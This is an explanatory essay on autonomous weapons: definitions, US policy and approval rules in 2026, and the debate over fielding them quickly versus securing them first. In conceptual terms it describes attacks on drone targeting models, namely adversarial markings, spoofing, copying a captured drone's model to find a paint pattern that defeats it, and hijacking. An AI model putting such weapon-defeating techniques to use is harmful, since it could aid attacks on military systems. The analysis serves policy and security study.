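# Autonomous Weapons: The Incentive to Field Them First and Whether Security Research Can Keep Pace

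## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to secure them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have used a few for decades, mainly shipboard guns that shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to aim at. Small drones have brought autonomy to ordinary ground units. A cheap aircraft can now carry a camera, a computer and a learned model (software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules). With these it can finish an attack after the enemy has cut its radio link.

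Such a drone is also a computer flying over hostile territory, so the enemy can forge the signals it receives, change the appearance of what it photographs, or search its software for defects. Securing the weapon means finding and fixing these weaknesses, if possible before the enemy uses them.

### Who picks the target

The term has no internationally agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The wording above follows the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), its policy directive on the subject. That definition depends on whether a person or the machine selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

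A remotely piloted drone fails that test because an operator steers it over a radio link or cable, watches its video and picks the target. It is still remotely piloted even if it can hold its altitude or fly home on its own.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the category too. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System helps staff find and choose targets, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from July 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington argue for moving this boundary, because software that can choose targets and direct weapons without a person's approval meets the definition whether or not it is inside a munition. By the logic of the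 definition, they seem right. A program that ranks targets for an officer who then studies the evidence is an aid, but it becomes part of a weapon if it is connected directly to a launcher. No definition proposed so far settles how to classify the program when the officer approves every suggestion within seconds.

People in the field describe the human's role by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and firing at a target.

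- **In the loop:** the weapon attacks only what a person has picked. A pilot chooses one enemy aircraft and launches a "fire and forget" missile, which then homes in on that aircraft by itself.
- **On the loop:** the weapon picks and fires while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, works this way in its automatic mode.
- **Out of the loop:** nobody supervises after launch. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions and then dives on the radar.

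Phalanx and Harpy are both autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons that an operator can override. The missile is "semi-autonomous". The two classes differ in how specific the operator's order is. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the target. If the order is to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects which tanks to attack.

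American practice may be moving from the first position to the second. Bloomberg's reporters read an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. According to their story, which NDTV carried, the doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

It is hard to establish how many weapons already work without human supervision. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both claims can be true only if "fully autonomous" means doing less than the whole job, so even specialists use the term loosely. Tan (2026) also complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*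 that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### A single strike, step by step

According to CSIS, a strike by one small drone in Ukraine usually takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Autonomy moves some of these jobs to the drone. Suppose a unit sends a drone to look for armoured vehicles inside a marked area, and the drone flies itself and chooses its targets.

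It has to sense its surroundings first. A camera supplies a stream of images, often with a thermal imager for use at night.

The drone locates itself with a satellite-navigation receiver, which calculates its position from the timing of signals from orbit. Inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) track its movement between satellite readings. They keep working when the satellite signal disappears, but their errors add up, so some drones also compare the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain.

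The onboard computer recognises targets using a model that developers have trained on thousands of labelled pictures. In flight, the model processes each camera frame and returns three things for every object it detects: a box around the object, a label such as "armoured vehicle" and a score for how well the object fits the label. Because the score depends only on patterns in pixels, the model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that the model makes an error. For instance, a marking on a vehicle might prevent the model from detecting it.

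The decision to attack comes next. In an autonomous drone, the mission software makes it using rules that people loaded before launch. The software checks whether the type of object is on the target list, the score is high enough, the object is inside the permitted area, and there is time left. In a semi-autonomous drone, the software sends the picture to an operator and waits for an answer. One aircraft may offer both modes, which can differ by a single setting. The Pentagon treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

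During the strike, the flight controller converts steering commands into motor speeds and keeps the target in view, and a fuze sets off the warhead.

The last job is to report back, which the drone does by radio, sending its position and video until it hits something. Another drone may then have to check the damage. Developers can use the recordings to train the next version of the model and send it to the fleet as a software update.

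Nearly every part in this chain takes in something from outside, such as light, satellite signals, radio messages, new software, or components from a supplier. The attack surface is every point where an enemy can reach the system. Autonomy changes the attack surface but does not clearly shrink it. A drone that needs no operator is harder to stop by jamming the radio, but it depends more on a model that the enemy can try to fool.

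### Malfunctions, attacks and the work of securing a weapon

The Department of Defense uses one word, "failure", for everything that can go wrong with such a weapon. The causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system forged signals). A stray drone can do much the same harm whatever the cause, but the engineer who has to prevent the next failure needs to know what caused this one.

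A malfunction is unintended and often happens at a rate that testers can estimate, whereas an attack is a failure that an enemy looks for and then repeats. For example, a recogniser might miss an armoured vehicle in one frame out of a thousand. As a malfunction this hardly matters, because the recogniser will probably detect the vehicle in the next frame. But an enemy who learns what the missed frames have in common can try to paint that feature on every vehicle in its army. If this works, the one-in-a-thousand rate no longer predicts how often the recogniser will miss them.

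The larger the fleet, the more the losses from a shared defect can exceed those from independent faults. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 2 percent chance of a motor fault, a commander can expect to lose about 20 and can send a few extra. But if all 1,000 have the same software defect, one attack may disable them all. A defect present in every copy of a system is called a common flaw.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June, draws a similar distinction. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and AI security as protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Attackers try to change the given conditions, so a good reliability figure is weak evidence of security.

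Security research is the work of finding, measuring and removing the ways an enemy could take over, mislead or disable a system. It need not concern any particular weapon. A researcher may study image recognisers in general and develop a new attack or defence years before anyone mounts a recogniser on a drone.

Test and evaluation is narrower and more official. It consists of trials that establish whether a particular weapon works and survives attack under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's directive calls for trials against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", repeated cyber tests, and retesting when the software later changes. Testers mostly try attacks that someone has already thought of, so the quality of a trial depends on the research before it. Trials in turn show researchers which laboratory attacks still work against a moving aircraft in bad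 weather.

### Why civilian technology matters

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Much of the technology in the strike drone above is dual-use. Its camera, navigation receiver and processor closely resemble those in phones and hobby aircraft, and its recogniser may be a freely available image model that a developer has retrained on military pictures.

US policy encourages this. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to build their own where security or the mission rules that out. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 prioritizes existing, open-source and commercial software over new development, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires people to review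 and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety.

Using civilian components in weapons has both security risks and benefits. An enemy can buy the same component, take it apart and practise attacking it, and a defect in a popular component may appear in many different weapons. But a widely used product also has many civilian users looking for defects, and a military that uses it can benefit from their repairs. Civilian supply also shortens any head start, since a rival can buy the same components.

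### What the United States requires before fielding

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revision kept the core definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The directive requires designers to build the weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this refers to human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A commander who assesses an area and then launches a weapon that chooses its own targets can satisfy the judgment requirement.

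Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon two times if the directive covers it. The first approval comes before formal development, which begins roughly when a programme moves from maturing a technology to engineering a product. The second comes before fielding, which means giving units the weapon for real operations, and a prototype counts if units use it that way. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required both approvals.

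| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown it with the actual controls, doctrine and training |
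| Security | The design includes safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures | The measures are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials, including enemy action | Trials have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

A weapon must go through both steps again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ "substantially" from those in the approved version. The directive does not define "substantially", though the interpretation of that word would largely determine how often weapons need new approval in a war where both sides keep changing their jamming and software.

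The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the officials do not have to find that a weapon is invulnerable.

The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against incoming objects, which would include a gun like Phalanx. The directive does not cover unarmed drones at all, even if they find targets for others. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It is unclear how often weapons have gone through the review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, and Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that either no programme had met the criteria or some had received waivers.

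The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Congress has so far mainly asked for information, by legally requiring the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive and about waivers. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law and add testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The full Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The bill expires if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

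The June memorandum, whose main purpose is to speed up military use of AI, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. News searches up to early December found no new text, so the 2023 version is the latest available to the public. It is not known whether the Pentagon has issued an update without publishing it, or what the update changes.

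Any new version will face the same difficulty as the old one. Reviews, trials and repairs take time, and they take longer when the enemy keeps adapting. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials have said that the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A military therefore has to decide how much time to spend securing its weapons when a rival may field its own sooner.

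## The case for fielding first

The Pentagon's current leaders would spend much less time on security before fielding than their predecessors did. In a January 2026 speech, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said he wants units to have autonomous weapons and other military AI as soon as they are usable, and wants engineers to improve them while soldiers use them. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, published the transcript as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*.

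### Why its supporters would not wait

Troops can die because a weapon has not arrived as well as because it fails, and Hegseth thinks the Pentagon has worried too little about delays. In the speech, he said the department now treats barriers in testing and in authorizations to operate (the security approvals a system needs before it may run on military networks) as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

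The war in Ukraine is the main evidence for fielding autonomous weapons first. Drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties there, according to an estimate in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Owen West, then the Pentagon's senior adviser on small drones, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that "our major risk here is risk aversion", a line he credited to Hegseth (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

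The harm from a delay depends on whether war comes before the delay ends. Ukraine suffers from every lost week, while a country at peace may suffer no harm. But West was speaking a few days into the American war with Iran, so his audience had no reason to think of the harm as hypothetical.

Supporters also argue that weapons get better mainly through use. Hegseth complained in Texas that his department does not accept failure, "so we never fail, which means we never learn". Russia's experience fits the argument. In 2018 it tried an uncrewed armed vehicle in Syria, which lost its signal and missed its targets. Its Lancet attack drone had a human pilot at the start of the war in Ukraine and has since gained autonomous targeting, according to *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

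The Pentagon has started to buy small drones on this principle. Travis Metz, who manages the purchases, told the senators that 25 companies had brought their drones to Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, where soldiers flew and scored them. The winners were to share orders for 30,000 one-way attack drones. Three more rounds would follow at six-month intervals, with larger orders and harder tests. All of this learning comes from trials on American soil, so the argument from use supports giving units early copies more strongly than it supports using those copies in war.

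Deterrence is another reason to field autonomous weapons first. A weapon deters only an enemy who knows about it and believes that it works, and a prototype in a laboratory meets neither condition. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril, told the New York Times that the United States and its two main rivals want AI weapons for deterrence, and described the aim as "mutually assured destruction". In nuclear strategy, where the phrase comes from, each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Cheap drones don't guarantee that. Luckey's comparison also leaves out a weakness of weapons that depend on software, which stop deterring an enemy once it finds a flaw they share and no longer believes they work.

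The last argument is that a rival would not hold back even if the United States did. The White House memorandum of June 2026 accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The diplomatic record partly supports the argument. The only major accord on military AI between Washington and Beijing is a non-binding pledge from 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and Russia has made no commitments, as The Indian Express reports. This shows that nobody has yet secured mutual restraint on autonomous weapons, but it is weaker evidence that such restraint is impossible.

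### The January memorandum

Hegseth turned these arguments into orders in an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum covers all military AI, from office chatbots to drone swarms. He predicts that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins".

Critics most often quote Hegseth's judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not estimate either risk or define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The balance of risks should differ between systems, since a model that drafts supply requests badly wastes a clerk's time and a model that picks targets badly can kill the wrong people, but he applies the same judgement to both.

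His best-known deadline concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models that AI companies sell. He wants the military to have the newest ones within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that cannot meet the deadline may lose the contract. The rule could affect targeting, though it does not obviously apply to the small image recogniser inside a strike drone. One of the memorandum's seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). A commercial model might therefore reach the staff who choose targets within a month of its release.

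Hegseth also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any non-statutory requirement and escalate other obstacles for immediate decision. The obstacles he lists include authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, certification, and contracting. He also wants more reciprocity, where one part of the Pentagon accepts a security approval that another part has already given.

Limiting the board to waiving non-statutory requirements protects less than it might seem to, because Directive 3000.09, which requires two rounds of senior review, is Pentagon policy and not law. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention the directive, but on a plain reading the board could waive it. The Senate bill on autonomous weapons therefore has a practical purpose, since the board could not waive a review required by law.

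Officials must report monthly on the seven projects' "deployment velocity" and on how quickly each completes a cycle of work. The projects had six months to show users a first result. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

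DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) contrasts this with the Biden administration's policies, which barred agencies from using AI in ways that could have unintended consequences.

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid particular military uses. This led to a public quarrel with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which refused the terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, responded at a Senate hearing in May that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the terms, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Their acceptance shows that the terms were commercially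 tolerable, but it does not settle whether Amodei was right about reliability.

### What the White House kept in June

In his 5 June memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump repeats the demand for speed. He orders that national security staff get the most advanced models "without delay" and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". But the White House also keeps requirements that a security researcher would ask for.

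Agencies must test the AI they adopt and make sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A robust system maintains its performance outside the conditions its designers intended, so robustness is closer than reliability to resisting an attack. A controllable system lets people monitor and correct what it does. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system that troops depend on.

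Trump gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to draw up baseline security practices for AI and standard methods for testing it. They were also to form partnerships with AI companies by then. These may include joint "red-team" exercises, in which friendly specialists play the attacker. He also asked for plans for a national security test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

The two memoranda do not contradict each other, but they set a numerical target and a monthly report for speed and set neither for the required testing of any particular weapon. Neither Hegseth nor Trump explains what should happen when a proper test would take longer than the schedule allows.

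### The money and the new command

The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops and fields uncrewed systems in large numbers, is the clearest sign of how seriously Washington takes the argument. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports a budget of $226 million for fiscal 2026 and a request of $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much.

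Joni Ernst, the Republican senator who chaired the May hearing, gave nearly the same figures. She added that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with these weapons at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief. Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and expected such policy to change more often.

Not all of the money is for autonomous weapons as the directive defines them. The group's remit includes larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot normally steers by video. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected the programme to deliver 300,000 by 2027.

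The published totals are hard to reconcile. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* lists $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and $20.6 billion for stopping enemy drones. The New York Times counted a little over $13 billion for autonomous systems. Reporters evidently group the programmes differently, so the trend is more reliable than any one total.

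On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters to run the effort under a four-star officer. Project Agincourt, a one-year project led by West and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, will prepare the command (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The project will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together and move buying decisions closer to front-line units. It will also test weapons in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

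Hegseth took the name from the battle of 1415 in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in heavy armour. He argues in his memorandum on the project that cheap, precise weapons in huge numbers now threaten the expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles the United States relies on, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The Army followed a day later with plans for its own command. It wants to field autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles and mine-clearing machines by fiscal 2028.

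Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the English eventually lost that war. Vincent obtained a one-page memo dated 30 November in which West and Strasiser set the next deadlines.

| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Guidance to the forces on setting up the command; orders to the services on careers in robotics |
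| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress on the command's special powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Choice of a first commander goes to the president |
| 1 October 2027 | Command begins initial operations |

Congress can still change the plan. The president may create a command and notify Congress within 60 days, but the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with narrower buying powers and its own authority over operational tests. West and Strasiser do not intend to wait for a law, and wrote that if none comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

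### What each side sees of the other

American officials point to China and Russia to explain the hurry. In September 2025 Xi Jinping hosted Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un at a military parade in Beijing that included several models of drone built to fly autonomously beside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such aircraft was behind China's, three US defence and intelligence officials told the New York Times. They also thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones.

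The US government then pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026, Anduril began making a comparable aircraft in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule, and one defence official said this was part of closing the gap.

The episode shows how little each side knows about the other's weapons. The Indian Express reports that budgets are secret, many programmes are still in development, and intelligence officers study factories, parades and arms sales for clues. A parade does not reveal whether an aircraft's software works, so a cautious planner will assume that it does. Beijing may have meant the display to deter, but the visible American response was to build faster.

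Planners who make this case can quote Chinese and Russian leaders. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Xi called technology the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition in 2024. Both were talking about technology in general, so their remarks are better evidence of ambition than of any particular weapon. Russian military planners were more specific in 2014, when they set a goal of making 30 percent of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025.

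China's official position on military AI is milder. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said that China had proposed international frameworks and favoured "a prudent and responsible attitude". Two unnamed US officials told the New York Times that China is developing swarms of dozens of drones that attack without human input, and that both China and Russia are experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions. These claims may well be accurate, but they describe secret programmes and come from officials of a rival government that is asking for $54.6 billion.

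Supporters of fielding first describe the United States as ahead in military AI but behind in small drones. In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to build on its lead in military AI, and in May Michael claimed an American lead of six to twelve months in AI models. Wicker told the March hearing that the Pentagon and American industry were "years behind the curve" in small drones. These claims can all be true, because the lead is in software and the gap is in cheap manufacturing.

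West blamed the gap in drones on "self-imposed restrictions and bureaucratic red tape". Wicker blamed Chinese subsidies and low prices, which gave China more than 90 percent of the world's non-military small drone market and left American drones 5 to 25 times as expensive. These problems need different remedies, and if Wicker is mostly right, shorter security reviews will do little to close the gap.

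He also mentioned that American forces cannot simply buy cheap Chinese drones, for fear of flaws in their software and supply chains. In this case, at least, the United States already accepts slower and more expensive procurement for the sake of security.

### Human review at machine speed

Military writers often describe decision-making as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief uses this cycle to argue that human review can become a handicap. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to nothing, but a person who must approve each action still needs seconds or minutes, however good the software gets. An enemy that also lets machines decide will complete many cycles in the time its opponent takes to complete one.

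Suppose 60 drones reach a base within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only six shots in that minute, so the other 54 drones get through unless the guns are allowed to fire without approval.

The article's evidence comes from computer security, where the race is easier to measure. The Zero Day Clock, maintained by a group of researchers, tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. Defenders who require a person to approve every repair have less and less time to get that approval.

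The article argues that human review sacrifices the speed that justified using the machine if the reviewer repeats its analysis, and adds little safety if the reviewer approves without checking. Some reviewers do catch errors that the AI misses, and the article supports keeping them. It does not recommend rushing to full autonomy in lethal decisions.

The case is strongest for defence against incoming weapons. At the May hearing, Michael gave the example of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before the missile releases decoys. A commander probably could not study and approve each shot in that time. Policy already allows this kind of defence by exempting supervised guns that protect bases and ships from senior review.

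The case is weaker for a strike drone that searches a marked area for armoured vehicles. A few seconds seldom matter there, and the better reason for autonomy is that the enemy may jam the radio link. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 does not make this distinction clearly. It says the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

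The figures on software flaws are also a reason for caution about fielding early. If attackers can use a newly disclosed flaw within a day, a military that has fielded drones with that flaw has very little time to fix them.

### Speed as the measure of success

The main objection to the whole approach is that the Pentagon measures success by how fast the forces adopt a technology, when it should measure whether the technology works. Abou-Elias and Hartung, researchers at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, make this argument about the January memorandum in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*.

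They think the Pentagon has made this mistake before. In Vietnam, the Army's chief of staff believed that new sensors had revolutionized warfare, but the Viet Cong found simple countermeasures. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials and contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but Congress's auditors found that the air forces had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed.

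The charge is a little too strong. Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact" and wants future funding to depend on these as well as on how much people use a system. But he asks for no measure of reliability or resistance to attack, and the monthly reports on the main projects are to focus on speed. An official who wanted to look good in those reports would have no reason to spend an extra month hunting for flaws.

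West and Strasiser offered something like a reply in a letter of October 2026, promising that "evidence will decide outcomes". Competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. New systems "will not be declared ready on paper", they wrote, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", as quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

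This is a serious answer to the complaint about performance. Soldiers will see that a drone cannot fly in wind or hit a moving truck, probably sooner than a long paper review would show it. But it addresses security much less completely. Metz told the senators that soldiers would score the small drones on ease of use and lethality, and a drone can do well on both while its software has a flaw that any competent attacker could exploit. Exercises reveal such a flaw only if someone plays the attacker with skill and enough time, and the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent test office in 2025. Combat is a harsher test, but an enemy who finds a common flaw in a small war has good reason to save it for a larger one.

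## The case for securing first

Supporters of securing first want a military to find and fix a weapon's security flaws before fielding it. They accept that soldiers may die waiting for the weapon. But they think an insecure weapon can be worse than none, because commanders will plan around it and give up the alternatives, and then the enemy may switch it off.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

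In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider explained how such a weakness could help cause a war. Digital technology makes a force more effective, but the more the force depends on it, the more an enemy gains by attacking it early. Schneider calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox.

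One of her examples is the SA-3, an anti-aircraft missile from the Cold War. Its advertised chance of a kill is 50 percent with the old analogue radar and between 72 and 99 percent with a digital upgrade. But the upgraded radar takes data from a network, runs complex software and contains computer parts from outside suppliers, and an enemy can attack through any of these. Its operators need less training, so they may be unable to spot a false picture on the screen and override it.

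Suppose country A guards its border with thousands of drones and has retired most of the artillery that used to do the job. Country B would lose an ordinary war, but its hackers have found a flaw that lets them ground the drones. The flaw is most useful on the first day of a war, before A knows about it, and A's next software update may fix it. So in a crisis B has a reason to attack at once, even if it would prefer peace. Even if A's planners don't know about this flaw, they know how little they could do without the drones, so they also have a reason to strike while the drones still work.

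Schneider compares this with Japan in 1941. Japan's navy ran on imported oil, and an American embargo that threatened to immobilise it weighed heavily in the decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The comparison is imperfect because Japan could measure its oil stocks, but B cannot be sure that its trick will work. If the trick fails, B has started a war it expected to lose. The paradox therefore describes a temptation that many governments would resist.

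Schneider was writing mainly about networks, and a drone that needs no radio link gives an enemy less of a network to attack, so autonomy could ease the paradox to that extent. But in a later article Schneider links the danger to centralisation as well as to dependence on data. Ten thousand drones that fly separately but carry the same model are centralised in the way that matters most to an attacker.

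Her remedy is to keep manual modes, train troops to fight without data links, and plan campaigns that do not depend on digital systems. She admits this is expensive and takes time away from practising with better equipment. In 2016 she thought no force could combine high capability with low vulnerability, and she considered a moderately capable, hard-to-attack force the most stable choice. The case for securing weapons first depends on research now being able to achieve both.

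### A thousand drones and one flaw

A shared flaw makes the paradox worse. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 5 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. About 50 will fail, and the chance that 100 or more will fail is below one in a billion. Now suppose the drones are mechanically perfect but share one software flaw, which the enemy has a 5 percent chance of exploiting. The average loss is still 50 drones, but the commander will lose either all 1,000 or none.

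Buying an extra 100 drones would comfortably cover the independent failures, but buying an extra 10,000 with the same flaw would leave the chance of total loss at 5 percent. Buying two separate designs helps more, provided their flaws are unrelated.

| 1,000 drones | Average loss | Chance of losing at least 500 | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% faults | 50 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
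| One design, one common flaw | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Two designs of 500, each with its own flaw | 50 | 9.75% | 0.25% |

The second design makes a limited failure more likely but a catastrophe much less likely. But two rival drones may use the same processor or open-source image model, which would reduce the benefit.

The 5 percent is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the real figure the way a factory measures motor faults. The real figure depends on how hard the enemy looks for a flaw, and a larger fleet gives the enemy more reason to look. The risk also accumulates, so a 5 percent chance each year becomes about 40 percent over ten years if nobody finds and repairs the flaw.

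The F-35 fighter is a partial parallel. It relies on a shared computer system to manage its maintenance, and a US Navy team playing the attacker broke into that system unnoticed. According to CNAS, hackers who did the same could ground a fleet that had no manual backup.

### Repair, hijacking and capture

Flaws are easier to fix before a weapon is fielded, when engineers only have to change the design. Afterward, the military has to fix thousands of copies, some of them in trenches or on ships, and it may have to stop using them in the meantime. Fiat Chrysler faced a similar problem when it had to recall about 1.4 million vehicles after hackers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee and drove it into a ditch.

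Software updates make many repairs cheaper than that, though every update channel gives an enemy another target. Learned models are harder to patch than ordinary programs. A developer can correct a faulty line of code, but correcting a model's behaviour usually means retraining it, which may change how it behaves in other situations, so testers have to start again. This makes late repair expensive, but that doesn't mean every flaw justifies delaying a weapon.

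A hijacked weapon could do more harm than a disabled one. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, warn that when an AI-enabled weapon behaves unexpectedly, the other side may not know whether a human intended it. A government that assumes the worst may retaliate, and if its own weapons also react at machine speed, the fighting can escalate before anyone can stop it. They are writing about malfunctions and misread intentions, but hijacking seems more dangerous because the hijacker chooses the moment and the target, and could be a third party who wants the two governments to fight. Hijacking is also harder than jamming, however. The argument applies better to long-range weapons near a tense border than to small drones with a range of a few kilometres, which give a hijacker few chances to start a war.

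If a military uses cheap drones in large numbers, the enemy will almost certainly capture some, since some will crash without exploding. An enemy who gets the onboard computer working can copy the model and test it in a laboratory, trying one paint pattern after another until the model no longer detects a vehicle. The enemy can then use that pattern against every other drone with the same model. Encryption and other anti-tamper measures can slow this down, so supporters of securing first want them in place before any drone crosses the front line.

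Supporters of fielding first point out that a weapon's owner also learns from using it. But early use favours whichever side adapts faster to what it learns. A military that needs months to approve a new model will probably adapt more slowly than an enemy that only has to repaint its equipment.

### Protection ahead of the weapon

Differential technology development means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. He reasoned that people often cannot prevent a technology from arriving but can still affect which technologies arrive first.

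An arms programme that followed this principle would pay researchers to attack its image recognisers before it placed a large order. It would develop tamper-resistant computers, secure updates and reliable ways to shut a weapon down, and it would delay any mode of operation that these defences did not yet cover. This work need not take a large share of the budget. One percent of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group for fiscal 2027 would be $546 million, more than twice the group's budget for the year before.

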